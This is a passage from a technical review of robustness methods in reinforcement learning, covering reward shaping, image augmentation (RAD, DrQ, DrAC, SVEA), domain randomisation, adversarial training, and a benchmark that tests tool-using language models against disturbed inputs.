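| Walker2d | 2,862 | 3,386 | −260 | −226 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | 1,626 | −314 | −362 | −138 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 379 | 338 | 446 |

The fitted potential nearly doubled Hopper's return under the corrupted reward. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the return improved somewhat but stayed negative, which is useless for a robot that should run forwards. Random potentials gave no consistent benefit, so the gain does not come from simply adding a shaping term. When Liu and colleagues restored the removed term on Walker2d in steps of one quarter, the return fell each time, from −188 to −197, −207, −252 and −260.

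These gains are consistent with the theorem that a potential cannot change the ranking of policies, because the theorem concerns exact returns. PPO estimates returns from a limited batch and stops after a fixed number of steps, so two rewards with the same optimum can produce estimates with different amounts of noise and lead to different policies when training ends. Liu and colleagues prove that their method leaves the exact worst-case value unchanged. They attribute the improvement to an adversary that no longer wastes its updates, and they measured the wasted updates directly in a small grid world with an explicit adversary. The robot tasks had no explicit adversary, so the benefit there may come partly from rewards that are easier to learn from.

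Fitting the potential added 10 to 30 minutes to each training run, or roughly 10 to 25 per cent. On HalfCheetah, for example, training took about 1 hour 50 minutes instead of 1 hour 30. The fit also needs enough sampled actions per state. With only four, performance on Hopper was worse than without the method.

The corrupted-reward tests did not measure robustness to altered dynamics, because the robots had the same weight, limbs and floor throughout and only the training signal was wrong. A policy that learned to run forwards despite bad rewards might still fall over if one leg became heavier. In the test closest to an ordinary environment shift, a robot arm was trained normally and its target was then moved. The fitted potential changed the return only from −6.05 to −5.85, well within the uncertainty of the results.

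### Shaping for retraining after a change

Potentials are more clearly useful when the agent can retrain after the environment changes. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) studies imitation learning in which an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and a new agent trains on that reward, possibly in a different environment. The inferred reward can be slow to learn from because the usual methods cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by a potential. EvIL therefore searches for a potential that speeds up retraining.

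The search uses an evolution strategy. It creates 64 randomly altered copies of the potential, trains a new agent with each and measures the area under its learning curve, which is larger when the agent improves sooner. It then moves the potential towards the copies that did best. Over 300 generations, this takes 19,200 training runs, although each covers only the early part of training. Using an expert's value function as the potential would take far less computation and is close to the theoretical ideal, but it hindered learning on three of four robots. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the function is accurate only in states the expert visits, while an agent early in training visits other states.

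They tested the potentials in simulations where 5 per cent of actions were random, and in others where the robots had different limb lengths and joint ranges. In both cases, agents that retrained with the evolved potential learned faster and reached higher returns than those that retrained on the inferred reward alone. Because the theorem holds under any dynamics, a potential from the old environment cannot change which policy is best in the new one. A potential that fits badly can still slow or misdirect learning.

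This is adaptation, because the successful policy was retrained in the changed environment. EvIL would not help a robot with frozen weights whose leg bent during a task. It also depends on a simulator that takes few resources to run, since Sapora and colleagues expect a real-world evolutionary search to use more resources than it would save.

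## Data augmentation and which changes it protects against

Data augmentation transforms data that the agent has already collected, so it requires no extra play. It can help where reward shaping cannot, such as when a Pong agent earns the same shaped reward by copying the opponent's paddle as by using the ball. If some training images hid the opponent's paddle, an agent that depended on it would make errors on those images, and training would push the agent towards using the ball. However, the designer has to know which transformations leave the right action unchanged.

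### When a transformation is harmless

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, define a harmless transformation by its effect on the value of each action. Let f be the transformation and ν its random settings, such as the direction and size of a shift. The condition is

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every state s, action a and setting ν.

If an augmentation preserves the value of every action, it also preserves the best action. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) adapts this condition to algorithms that learn a policy and a value function. An augmentation f with parameters ν must leave both unchanged: V(s) = V(f(s, ν)) and π(a | s) = π(a | f(s, ν)).

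Whether a transformation is safe depends on the task. Recolouring the background of the cart-pole task is harmless, because colour affects neither the physics nor the reward. In the maze with green and purple signals, recolouring could turn one signal into the other and send the agent to the wrong goal.

Mirroring an image is usually safe when a network only has to name the object in it, but in the cart-pole task it changes which action is correct. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, a push to the right accelerates it back toward upright at about 13.8 radians per second squared. In the mirrored image the pole leans to the left, and the same push would accelerate it further left at about 15.4 radians per second squared. The mirrored image is useful only if the designer also swaps the left and right pushes.

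Some transformations satisfy the condition only approximately. Suppose an image 84 pixels wide shows exactly the 4.8 units of track on which the cart may move. Shifting the image by 4 pixels moves the cart by about 0.23 units. The shift hardly matters in the middle of the track, but near the end it could put the cart beyond the limit.

### Shifting, recolouring and blending images

Random shift is the simplest of the common transformations. Kostrikov and colleagues pad an 84-by-84-pixel image with 4 pixels on each side, repeating the edge pixels, and then crop the result to a random 84-by-84 square. This moves the content by up to 4 pixels in each direction, which gives 81 possible positions.

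Random convolution changes colours and textures by replacing each pixel with a randomly weighted sum of the colours around it. A grey robot on a blue floor might become orange on green, while its outline stays recognisable. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this and nine other transformations in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, including cropping, rotation and covering a small patch of the image. Their agents received several consecutive frames at once, from which they could infer speed. All the frames in a stack had to undergo the same random transformation, because a stationary robot would appear to move if each frame shifted separately.

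Random overlay blends the observation o with an unrelated picture m:

õ = (1 − α)o + αm.

With α = 0.5, a pixel of brightness 200 and an overlay pixel of brightness 100 combine to give 150. The robot remains visible, but it looks as if it is seen through a reflection in a window.

### Faster learning in an unchanged environment

RAD, a method from Laskin and colleagues, transforms the images before the agent trains on them and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. On a task in which a simulated robot learns to walk from images, SAC scored 42 after 500,000 steps without augmentation and 918 with it. A version of SAC that received the robot's joint positions and speeds directly scored 948, so augmentation removed nearly all the disadvantage of learning from images.

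Kostrikov and colleagues developed a similar method, DrQ, at about the same time. They had noticed that SAC's scores fell as its image-processing network grew from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, a sign that the larger networks were overfitting to limited experience. With random shifts, networks of all sizes did about equally well. DrQ also averages the Q-learning target over K transformed copies of the next state:

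y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σ Q(f(s′, ν_k), a_k).

As Laskin and colleagues point out, these results concern the speed of learning, because the agents were tested in the same environment they trained in. A later test suggests that DrQ's random shifts give limited protection against other visual changes. Kostrikov and colleagues reported that DrQ scored 963 on a task in which the agent swings a ball into a cup. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) trained a simpler version of DrQ on the same task. When they changed the colours, the agent scored 365.

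Laskin and colleagues measured generalisation on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically, by training PPO on 200 levels and testing it on unseen ones. In BigFish, random cropping raised the test score from 4.3 to 6.7. In Jumper, the agent has to find its way through new maps, and altering the pixels of a familiar map gives it no practice at that. None of the eight transformations improved on plain PPO's Jumper score of 6.0.

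### How augmentation distorts PPO's updates

RAD can also make PPO worse. In BigFish, random convolution lowered the test score from 4.3 to 1.2. Raileanu and colleagues identified a fault in the calculation, though another possible reason is that the fish's appearance matters in the game.

PPO's updates depend on the ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to the old policy's. Before the first update the policies are identical, so every ratio should be 1. RAD, however, transforms the image only for the new policy, and the ratio becomes

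π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s).

If the network gives a push to the left a probability of 0.5 on the original image and 0.7 on a recoloured copy, PPO's probability ratio is 1.4 before any update. If the push had a positive advantage, PPO clips the ratio as if the policy had already changed too much, and the agent learns nothing from that example.

Augmentation can also give an example too much weight. If an action has a probability of 0.01 on the original image and 0.5 on the augmented copy, the ratio is 50. PPO does not clip large ratios when the advantage is negative, so this example counts 50 times as much as it should.

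Raileanu and colleagues' remedy, DrAC, computes the ordinary PPO objective from original images only. The transformed images enter through two penalties:

G_π = KL[ π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s, ν)) ]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s, ν)))².

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are the same. If the probabilities of pushing left and right are 0.5 and 0.5 on the original image and 0.7 and 0.3 on the copy, the first penalty is about 0.09. If the value estimates are 60 and 55, the second is 25. The agent then maximises

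J_DrAC = J_PPO − α_r(G_π + G_V),

where α_r sets the weight of the penalties. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this explicit regularisation, because the penalties directly demand equal outputs. RAD's regularisation is implicit, since it only shows the network varied images.

On three Procgen games, RAD with greyscale images or random convolution did much worse than plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat PPO with the same transformations. The damage therefore came from how RAD applied the transformations. The two methods were much closer with the best transformation for each game. With PPO's test score set to 100, RAD averaged 131 over all 16 games and DrAC 138, each with a standard deviation of about 10. DrAC averaged 127 with only the policy penalty and 115 with only the value penalty.

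The penalties encourage invariance but don't guarantee it. Raileanu and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in images from the training levels and measured how much the agents' action probabilities changed, where zero means no change. The average was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for a version of DrAC that selected its transformations automatically.

### Noisy targets in Q-learning

Augmentation can destabilise the targets in Q-learning, which has no probability ratio to distort. DQN uses a frozen copy of the network to keep the targets steady, but randomly transforming the next image makes them vary again. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the highest estimate for the next state is 60 on the original image, which gives a target of 60.4. If the estimate is 50 on one transformed image and 70 on another, the target is 50.5 or 70.3, depending on which image the algorithm draws.

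Kostrikov and colleagues present augmentation as reducing this kind of variance, while Hansen and colleagues found that augmentation increased it. Both can be right, because averaging over several mildly shifted copies can cancel some of the network's errors, whereas a single strongly recoloured copy can add a large new one. Averaging over more copies also takes longer. With random convolution, DrQ needed about six times as much computing time as Hansen and colleagues' own method, SVEA, to match its sample efficiency.

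SVEA computes the target y from the original next image and trains the network to predict it from both versions of the current image:

loss = α(Q(s, a) − y)² + β(Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)²,

usually with α = β = 0.5. The original images keep a fixed share of the training, which addresses a second problem that Hansen and colleagues identified. When the agent learns only from transformed images, its estimates for ordinary ones can suffer.

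Algorithms such as SAC and PPO train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. SVEA trains the actor on original images only. The actor still benefits from augmentation because it shares an image-processing network with the critic.

Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a mark or push a cube. They trained each agent in one fixed scene, then measured its success in 25 other scenes with different camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds. All the agents used random shifts, and two also used random convolution.

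| Agent | Reaching: training scene | Reaching: changed scenes | Pushing: training scene | Pushing: changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 100% | 60% | 76% | 26% |
| DrQ with random convolution | 59% | 77% | 13% | 12% |
| SVEA with random convolution | 100% | 89% | 72% | 48% |

In the reaching task, adding random convolution to DrQ reduced the agent's success in training but increased it in the changed scenes, so choosing between the two agents by training score would have favored the less robust one. In the harder pushing task, DrQ with random convolution barely learned, so it had little skill to lose when the scene changed. SVEA mostly avoided this trade-off between training success and robustness, although it still lost a third of its pushing success in the changed scene.

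### Augmenting the actor or the critic

DrAC constrains both the actor and the critic, while SVEA applies strong augmentation only to the critic. Echchahed and Castro describe a 2024 successor, SADA, that augments the inputs of both and tolerates a broader range of transformations. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, which studies vision-language-action models, much larger networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements.

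One study took two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, that had already learned from demonstrations, and trained them further with PPO on ten simulated tabletop tasks. It then tested them on 1,662 variations with different textures, lighting, object layouts, camera positions or sensor noise. The table gives success rates when different parts of the model received images with a random overlay.

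| Part with augmented images | π0.5: original tasks | π0.5: changed tasks | GR00T: original tasks | GR00T: changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.2% | 73.9% | 95.4% | 66.0% |
| Actor and critic | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Actor only | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Critic only | 98.0% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 66.0% |

Augmenting the actor destroyed skills that the models had before PPO training, when π0.5 succeeded on 78.8 per cent of the original tasks. Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that the altered images led the actor to produce too many bad actions, and that PPO therefore clipped too many of its updates. This fits the fault that Raileanu and colleagues described, because the robots acted on clean images and only the updates used altered ones. Augmenting the actor might still work with a consistency penalty like DrAC's, which lets the PPO objective use clean images, but the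 study did not test one.

Augmenting only the critic's images helped the actor indirectly. The image-processing part of each model was frozen, and the actor trained only on clean images. The actor learned from the critic's advantage estimates, which may have become more reliable when the critic had to give similar values to clean and altered views.

The collapse is convincing because it was nearly total and occurred in both models. The gain of 7.8 points for π0.5 is less certain, since each setting had only one training run. The model without augmentation was ahead on changed camera positions and sensor noise for much of training, by up to 12 points, and fell behind only in the last quarter. If training had stopped earlier, the model without augmentation might have scored higher.

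### Matching the transformation to the change

Random shifts raised GR00T's success rate on the changed tasks from 66.0 to 76.0 per cent, but overlays did not improve it on average. Each transformation helped most with the changes it resembled. Overlays raised π0.5's success rate under sensor noise by 27.1 points. Shifts raised GR00T's success rate with new camera positions by 19.4 points, while overlays lowered it by 5.4 points. Applying both transformations to the same image was worse than using the better one alone, perhaps because too little of the original image remained clear.

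Hansen and colleagues' results on five simulated control tasks follow a similar pattern. These are average scores out of a possible 1,000:

| Agent and transformation | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ, random shift only | 603 | 578 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, random overlay | 889 | 848 |

SVEA scored almost the same with random convolution as with overlay when the colours changed. When videos played behind the robot, overlay scored higher on all five tasks, by 44 to 212 points. Random convolution changes the colours of a scene but adds no new objects, whereas an overlay fills the image with unfamiliar shapes, as a video does.

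Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, call this dependence on the chosen transformation "generalisation bias". To reduce it, they apply either random convolution or random overlay to each image, with equal probability, and report that this improves generalisation. Each image gets only one transformation, so it stays easier to read than under Grooten and Vanschoren's combination, which applies both at once.

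The best transformation for a task is not always obvious. Raileanu and colleagues found that Ninja and Jumper, two games that look alike, benefited most from different transformations. They therefore let the algorithm choose during training, favouring transformations that have recently led to high returns but sometimes trying the others. With PPO again at 100, this version averaged 140 on unseen levels, compared with 133 when every game used cropping and 103 when the algorithm chose at random. However, it judges transformations by returns in the training levels, so it cannot account for a moving background that the robot will face later if training gives no hint of one.

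### New scenery, new roads and a new arm

The RL-ViGen benchmark tests how far this protection extends by varying scenery, lighting, camera position and sometimes the robot itself. Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed its published results by comparing each agent's test score with its score at the end of training. They had to read the training scores off published graphs, so the drops in score below are approximate.

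The robot-arm tests used the simulator Robosuite. The easy version changed the background, and the hard version also had moving lights, a recoloured arm and a video background. A separate test replaced the arm with other arm models. In the driving simulator CARLA, agents trained on highways and then faced different weather, or roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. DrQ-v2 is a successor to DrQ, and PIE-G uses visual features from a network pretrained on other images.

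| Change | DrQ-v2 | SVEA | PIE-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: easy visual changes | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| Robot arm: hard visual changes | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| Robot arm: different arm | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Driving: easy weather | 58% | none | 37% |
| Driving: hard weather | 96% | 76% | 76% |
| Driving: new road layouts | 100% | 96% | 87% |

DrQ-v2 had a higher training return than SVEA on the robot-arm tasks (461 against 406), but after the easy visual changes it scored 48 against SVEA's 242. Both methods use augmentation. DrQ-v2's random shifts help it learn quickly from images but give it little training on unfamiliar colours and backgrounds.

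SVEA's advantage nearly disappeared when the arm changed, and all seven methods that Wibowo and colleagues compared lost between 75 and 84 per cent of their performance. A different arm looks different and also moves differently in response to the same command. Recolouring stored images cannot prepare an agent for the change in movement, because the images are still paired with the original arm's movements. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator itself, could supply examples of how other arms move.

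In CARLA, SVEA's performance did not drop in easy weather, but it fell by 96 per cent on the new roads. The car was the same, but the new layouts required different steering. Like the new maps in Jumper, they required decisions that the agent had not practised, and altering images of the highway could not provide that practice.

Relative losses can also make a weak agent look robust. The original DrQ lost 58 per cent of its training score on the new roads, the smallest loss of the seven, partly because it drove poorly even in training, where it scored 38, compared with about 90 for SVEA, DrQ-v2 and PIE-G. It still had the highest score on the new roads, at only 16.

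### Augmenting whole transitions

Augmentation can also create new examples of how the environment behaves. Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, transform complete transitions (state, action, reward and next state). Each new transition must be possible under the environment's dynamics and have the correct reward.

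Mirroring the cart-pole task meets this requirement if the designer changes the sign of all four numbers in both states, swaps left and right pushes, and keeps the reward at 1. In other tasks, the reward has to change too. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, earns reward for moving forwards. Swapping its front and back legs turns a forward step into a backward one, so the forward-progress part of the reward must change sign.

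For tasks in which a robot arm moves an object to a goal, Corrado and Hanna replaced the goal in stored transitions with a random new one and recalculated the reward. The object's movement stays valid because it does not depend on where the goal is. In a block-pushing task, adding one relabelled copy of each transition halved the experience the agents needed. Relabelling might help because it covers a wider range of situations, or because some of the new goals lie where the object already is, creating extra examples of success.

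To test whether relabelling helps by adding variety or by adding successes, Corrado and Hanna tried a version that never placed the new goal near the object. This version added variety but no successes, and it worked as well as ordinary relabelling in three of the four arm tasks. Extra successes did help with pushing the block and with a simple navigation task, but generating too many of them slowed learning. They conclude that wider coverage of states and actions often matters much more than denser reward.

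The number of new transitions generated per update also mattered. In a task where the arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, the agents always succeeded by the end of training when the algorithm generated 16 new transitions per update, but learned nothing when it generated two, even though augmented data made up the same share of each batch. Generating more transitions means the agent reuses each one less often.

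Corrado and Hanna also trained three of the arm agents with goals from only one quarter of the available area and tested them with goals from all of it. Wider coverage again improved the results. This robustness to new goals does not extend to a heavier object or a more slippery table, because by definition every transition that the method creates obeys the dynamics of the training environment.

Even that requirement can be hard to meet. Before mirroring Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, Corrado and Hanna had to correct its description, which gave the left foot a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Otherwise, swapping the legs would have produced movements that the robot could not make. A real robot with one worn foot would have the same problem, because mirrored data would train it as if both feet had the same friction.

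## Training in varied or hostile environments

To give an agent practice with a heavier limb or a slippery floor, the designer has to change the simulator and let the agent act in it. Data augmentation cannot provide this practice, but domain randomisation can, by randomly drawing new simulator settings throughout training.

### Randomising the simulator

The designer chooses which parameters to vary and sets a range for each. On the cart-pole task, the ranges might be 0.3 to 0.9 for pole length and 0.05 to 0.5 for pole mass. At the start of every episode, the program draws a value for each parameter to use throughout that episode. The learning algorithm stays the same and trains a single policy on all the episodes. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) uses this procedure for a cart-pole, drawing each parameter uniformly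 from an interval around its nominal value.

The agent doesn't normally observe the values drawn. As *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) explains, its value function therefore comes to estimate an average over the settings φ:

Q(s, a) ≈ E[ Q(s, a; φ) ], with φ drawn from the chosen ranges.

Suppose that in some state, pushing right is worth 60 with a short pole and 20 with a long one, while pushing left is worth 45 with either. If the two lengths are equally common, pushing right is worth 40 on average and pushing left 45, so the agent pushes left even when the pole is short.

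Randomisation produces the real consequences of changed physics, unlike a transformation of recorded data, because the simulator computes every step under the new settings. But the designer needs a simulator with adjustable settings, and the agent has to collect new experience in it.

*Zero-shot Transfer* and *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021) use the term data augmentation for both techniques. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2023) uses it for noise added to an environment's observations and rewards during training.

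### Why wide ranges make a policy cautious

The earlier example of the robot and the ledge shows how randomisation can reduce performance. The short route beside the ledge has a return of −10 on a dry floor and about −17.7 on a wet one, while the longer route has a return of −12 on both. If a fraction q of the training floors are wet, the short route averages about −10 − 7.7q, which is worse than −12 once q exceeds about 0.26. The agent then learns to take the longer route even on dry floors, because it cannot tell which floors are wet. With half the floors wet, it averages −12, whereas an agent that could observe the floor's condition would average −11.

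No amount of extra training would recover that difference. Varied physics is also harder to learn, a cost that longer training might reduce. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, measured the combined effect on 18 simulated control tasks. They trained PPO, SAC and the model-based TD-MPC2 either without randomisation or with one of four ranges, which multiplied the nominal values as follows:

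| Training range | Mass | Friction | Limb length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |

Training also randomised joint damping and motor strength. In 15 test environments close to the nominal settings, narrow randomisation often did better than none, but wider ranges could reduce the gain. None of the three algorithms consistently benefited more than the others. Hamed and colleagues report the best training run in each condition, so a typical run may be less reliable than these results suggest.

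Training over even a small range of conditions can help. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balances an inverted pendulum, and the experimenters varied the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10 per cent either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised settings, a policy trained with this variation scored 643, compared with 440 for one trained on fixed settings. During training, the policy trained with variation scored lower (398 against 428), which the paper attributes to more conservative learning. However, training averages usually include early, unskilled episodes, so they are a poor measure of the finished policy's precision. The fixed policy also scored no worse in the randomised test than in training, so the changed settings may not explain its lower test score.

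Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises that engineers who need precision should measure the real robot first and randomise only what remains uncertain. Lee also warns against implausible combinations of parameters. For example, a longer pole of the same material is heavier, so drawing length and mass independently produces many poles that the agent will never encounter.

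### Changes outside the chosen parameters

A range can only cover parameters that the simulator lets the designer change. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that changing a simulated robot's mass, friction or damping is equivalent to leaving them alone and adding an extra torque at the joints:

nominal dynamics = commanded torque + extra torque(state; parameters).

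The simulator's equations determine the form of the extra torque. If they model the joints as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce a springy joint.

Cha and colleagues generated extra torque with a small, untrained neural network that takes the robot's state as input. They gave the network new random weights at the start of each episode, so the walking policy had to cope with many different disturbances. They limited the torque to 50 newton-metres and left half of the parallel simulations undisturbed so that the policy could still learn a normal gait.

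A further test used a simulated humanoid with springy joints, which neither method had included in training, commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second. With ordinary randomisation, two of three training runs produced policies that collapsed, and the third made no progress. Policies trained with random networks averaged 0.36 metres per second, less than half the commanded speed. On the real robot, which weighs about 100 kilograms, every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell on a soft gym mat, while every policy trained with random networks crossed it. The random-network method assumes that the difference between simulator and reality acts like a limited torque that depends on the robot's state.

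### Widening the range and inferring the parameters

A designer can widen the training range as the agent improves instead of fixing it in advance. Cart-pole training might start with pole lengths between 0.45 and 0.55 and extend either end whenever the agent balances the poles there reliably. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2019 robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube as an example. This approach makes early learning easier, but it assumes that success in the simulator is a good signal for when to widen the range and that the final range covers the conditions at deployment. Lee adds that training should keep some of the earlier, easier cases, since the agent may otherwise forget them. The final policy can still be too cautious, because it has to work across the whole range without knowing the current setting.

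Another approach trains the agent to infer the conditions it is in. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-free version called Rapid Motor Adaptation. An expert policy first trains with PPO in a randomised simulator and receives the hidden parameters, such as mass or friction, as an extra input. A second network then learns to estimate those parameters from recent states and actions, using the simulator's true values as training targets. At deployment, the policy uses the estimates in place of the true values. This assumes that recent movements reveal the parameters before a mistake has serious consequences, and that the simulator varied the kinds of parameters found in the real environment.

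Byrd and colleagues' own method adds such an estimator to the model-based agent DreamerV2. In one of their tasks, a robot arm must move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right, so no single movement suits every object. DreamerV2 scored 168 without the estimator and 555 with it, while SAC, which also had no estimator, scored 75. In another task, a paddle throws a ball of unknown mass. Byrd and colleagues designed this task to require knowledge of the mass, but SAC scored 946 and the agent with the estimator only 789, so knowing the hidden parameter is not always decisive.

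### Training against an adversary

To approximate training for the worst case, Stanton and colleagues added a learned adversary to SAC. For an action a in state s, ordinary training uses the value of the next state s′ in its target. They first displaced that state by an amount δ:

y = r + γQ(s′ + δ(s, a), a′), with the size of δ less than ε.

Here a′ is the action the policy would take in the displaced state. The adversary learns a δ that makes the value as low as possible. With a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.99, displacing the next state from one worth 60 to one worth 57 lowers the target from 60.4 to 57.4. A displacement hardly changes the value when the pole is steady but can greatly reduce it when the pole is about to fall, so the agent learns to avoid states close to failure.

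The adversary alters the targets that the algorithm computes from stored transitions, so no one has to adjust the simulator or list the possible changes. Stanton and colleagues assume that a real change will resemble small displacements of the next state. If training solved the problem exactly, the policy would have a performance guarantee only against changes the adversary could produce. A much heavier leg, for example, might displace the robot's next state by more than ε allows.

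The policies were trained with ε set to about 0.007 and tested on robots with altered body mass or ground friction. Adversarial training improved robustness on Hopper, Walker2d and a four-legged robot, with almost no loss of performance on the unaltered tasks. It did not clearly help on HalfCheetah or a humanoid. Too large an ε can prevent the agent from learning, and no single value worked well for all five robots. Engineers could raise ε until performance on the unaltered task begins to drop, but on HalfCheetah and the humanoid this produced much the same policy as plain SAC.

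### Whether training should match deployment

Hamed and colleagues' second set of tests casts some doubt on the value of training an agent under the conditions it will meet. These tests used settings outside the narrow training range, such as masses of 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times normal. The broad and extensive ranges covered all these settings, yet they did not consistently produce better policies than the narrow range. Wider training spreads the agent's experience over more kinds of physics, leaving less practice with each.

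Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found cases in which training under the test conditions was worse than training under simpler ones. They compare this to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind. They built small grid versions of the Atari games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, in which a program could list every state and calculate the probability of every transition. They then added noise to those probabilities:

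T_δ(s_i, a, s_j) = (|S| · p_ij + δ_ij) / (|S| + Σ_j δ_ij).

Here p_ij is the original probability of moving from state i to state j after action a, and |S| is the number of states. Each δ_ij comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise allows transitions that are normally impossible, such as a ghost jumping across the maze. The formula can also give negative probabilities. If the program sets these to zero and rescales the rest, roughly 4 per cent of moves under low noise and 17 per cent under high noise lead to an arbitrary state.

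Bono and colleagues created 60 game variations (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout) by combining different grids, noise levels and behaviours of the ghosts or the opponent's paddle. They tested agents in each noisy game, comparing those trained in it with those trained in the noise-free version. The agents stored their Q-values in a table rather than a neural network. Each trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

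On the hardest Pac-Man grid, agents trained without noise scored higher in noisy tests than agents trained with noise. This held at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and two exploration methods. In Pong and Breakout, agents trained without noise did at least as well as those trained with it. The effect also appeared when agents trained against randomly moving ghosts and then faced ghosts that could teleport. In some Pac-Man variations, however, agents trained with noise scored higher.

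With enough training, an agent that practises in the test environment should find the best policy for it, so the advantage of noise-free training must come from learning more within a limited number of episodes. Random jumps probably make it harder to tell which actions are good, while doing little to change which action is best.

Bono and colleagues explain the result by differences in what the agents explored. For each pair of agents, they measured the percentage of state-action pairs that only one had tried. The agent trained without noise did as well or better when both had explored nearly the same pairs, but the agent trained with noise tended to do better when their exploration differed more. The icy maze described earlier fits this explanation, since the ice put the agent in situations it had stopped encountering in training.

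Overlapping exploration can explain why training without noise doesn't necessarily hurt, but it doesn't explain why such training would help. A reported statistic also conflicts with the explanation. If different exploration harms the noise-free agent, its lead should shrink as the difference in exploration grows, so the two should be negatively correlated. The paper reports positive correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. However, its comparison of group averages supports the explanation, so the sign may be an error.

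Learning tables of values for small grids is also very different from deep reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the paper, by Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), reports consistent results for DQN, but only on Pac-Man, and neither version establishes whether the conclusions extend to deep methods. Random jumps differ from a lasting change in mass or friction, which can change the correct action in every state. The results are therefore weak evidence for training a robot only at its nominal weight.

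Training with noise can improve an agent's performance even in tests without noise. Khraishi and Okhrati trained PPO, SAC and TD3 on five simulated robots with various kinds of noise, then tested them without it. The best kind of noise raised PPO's return on Walker2d from 1,806 to 3,425. The largest gains were 34 per cent for SAC and 19 per cent for TD3. Each of these results is the best from nine kinds of noise at six rates, so some of the gains are probably due to luck.

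### Language models that use tools

Zhou and colleagues tested randomised training on language models that call software tools, for example to look up a record. Their benchmark contains 199 tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance in four groups. Observation disturbances include typing errors in the user's request. Action disturbances add a confusing extra tool, often with the same name as the correct one. Their "reward" disturbances are misleading names or descriptions of a tool's cost or speed, and do not change the score itself. Transition disturbances make the model's first tool call fail with a runtime error, such as a timeout, so the model has to try again.

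They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, a model-free policy-gradient method, and replaced the roughly 4,000 ordinary training examples with examples containing disturbances from the first three groups. They could not include runtime errors, which occur only after the model acts, because the method edited prompts in advance. This makes the training close to data augmentation, despite its name. The baseline was a published model trained by the same method on the ordinary examples. The table gives each model's accuracy on undisturbed tasks, then the percentage points it lost under each group of disturbances.

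| | Ordinary training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, undisturbed | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Loss: observation | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Loss: action | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Loss: misleading tool descriptions | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Loss: runtime errors | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Randomised training recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to misleading descriptions, without reducing accuracy on undisturbed tasks. It also recovered about 27 per cent of the performance lost to runtime errors, which were absent from training. It did not reduce the loss from confusing extra tools, even though training included them.

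The runtime improvement seems to come from the model trying again more often, though sometimes with the wrong tool or the wrong details. Failed tests fell from 808 to 702. Cases where the model gave up without calling a tool again fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460.

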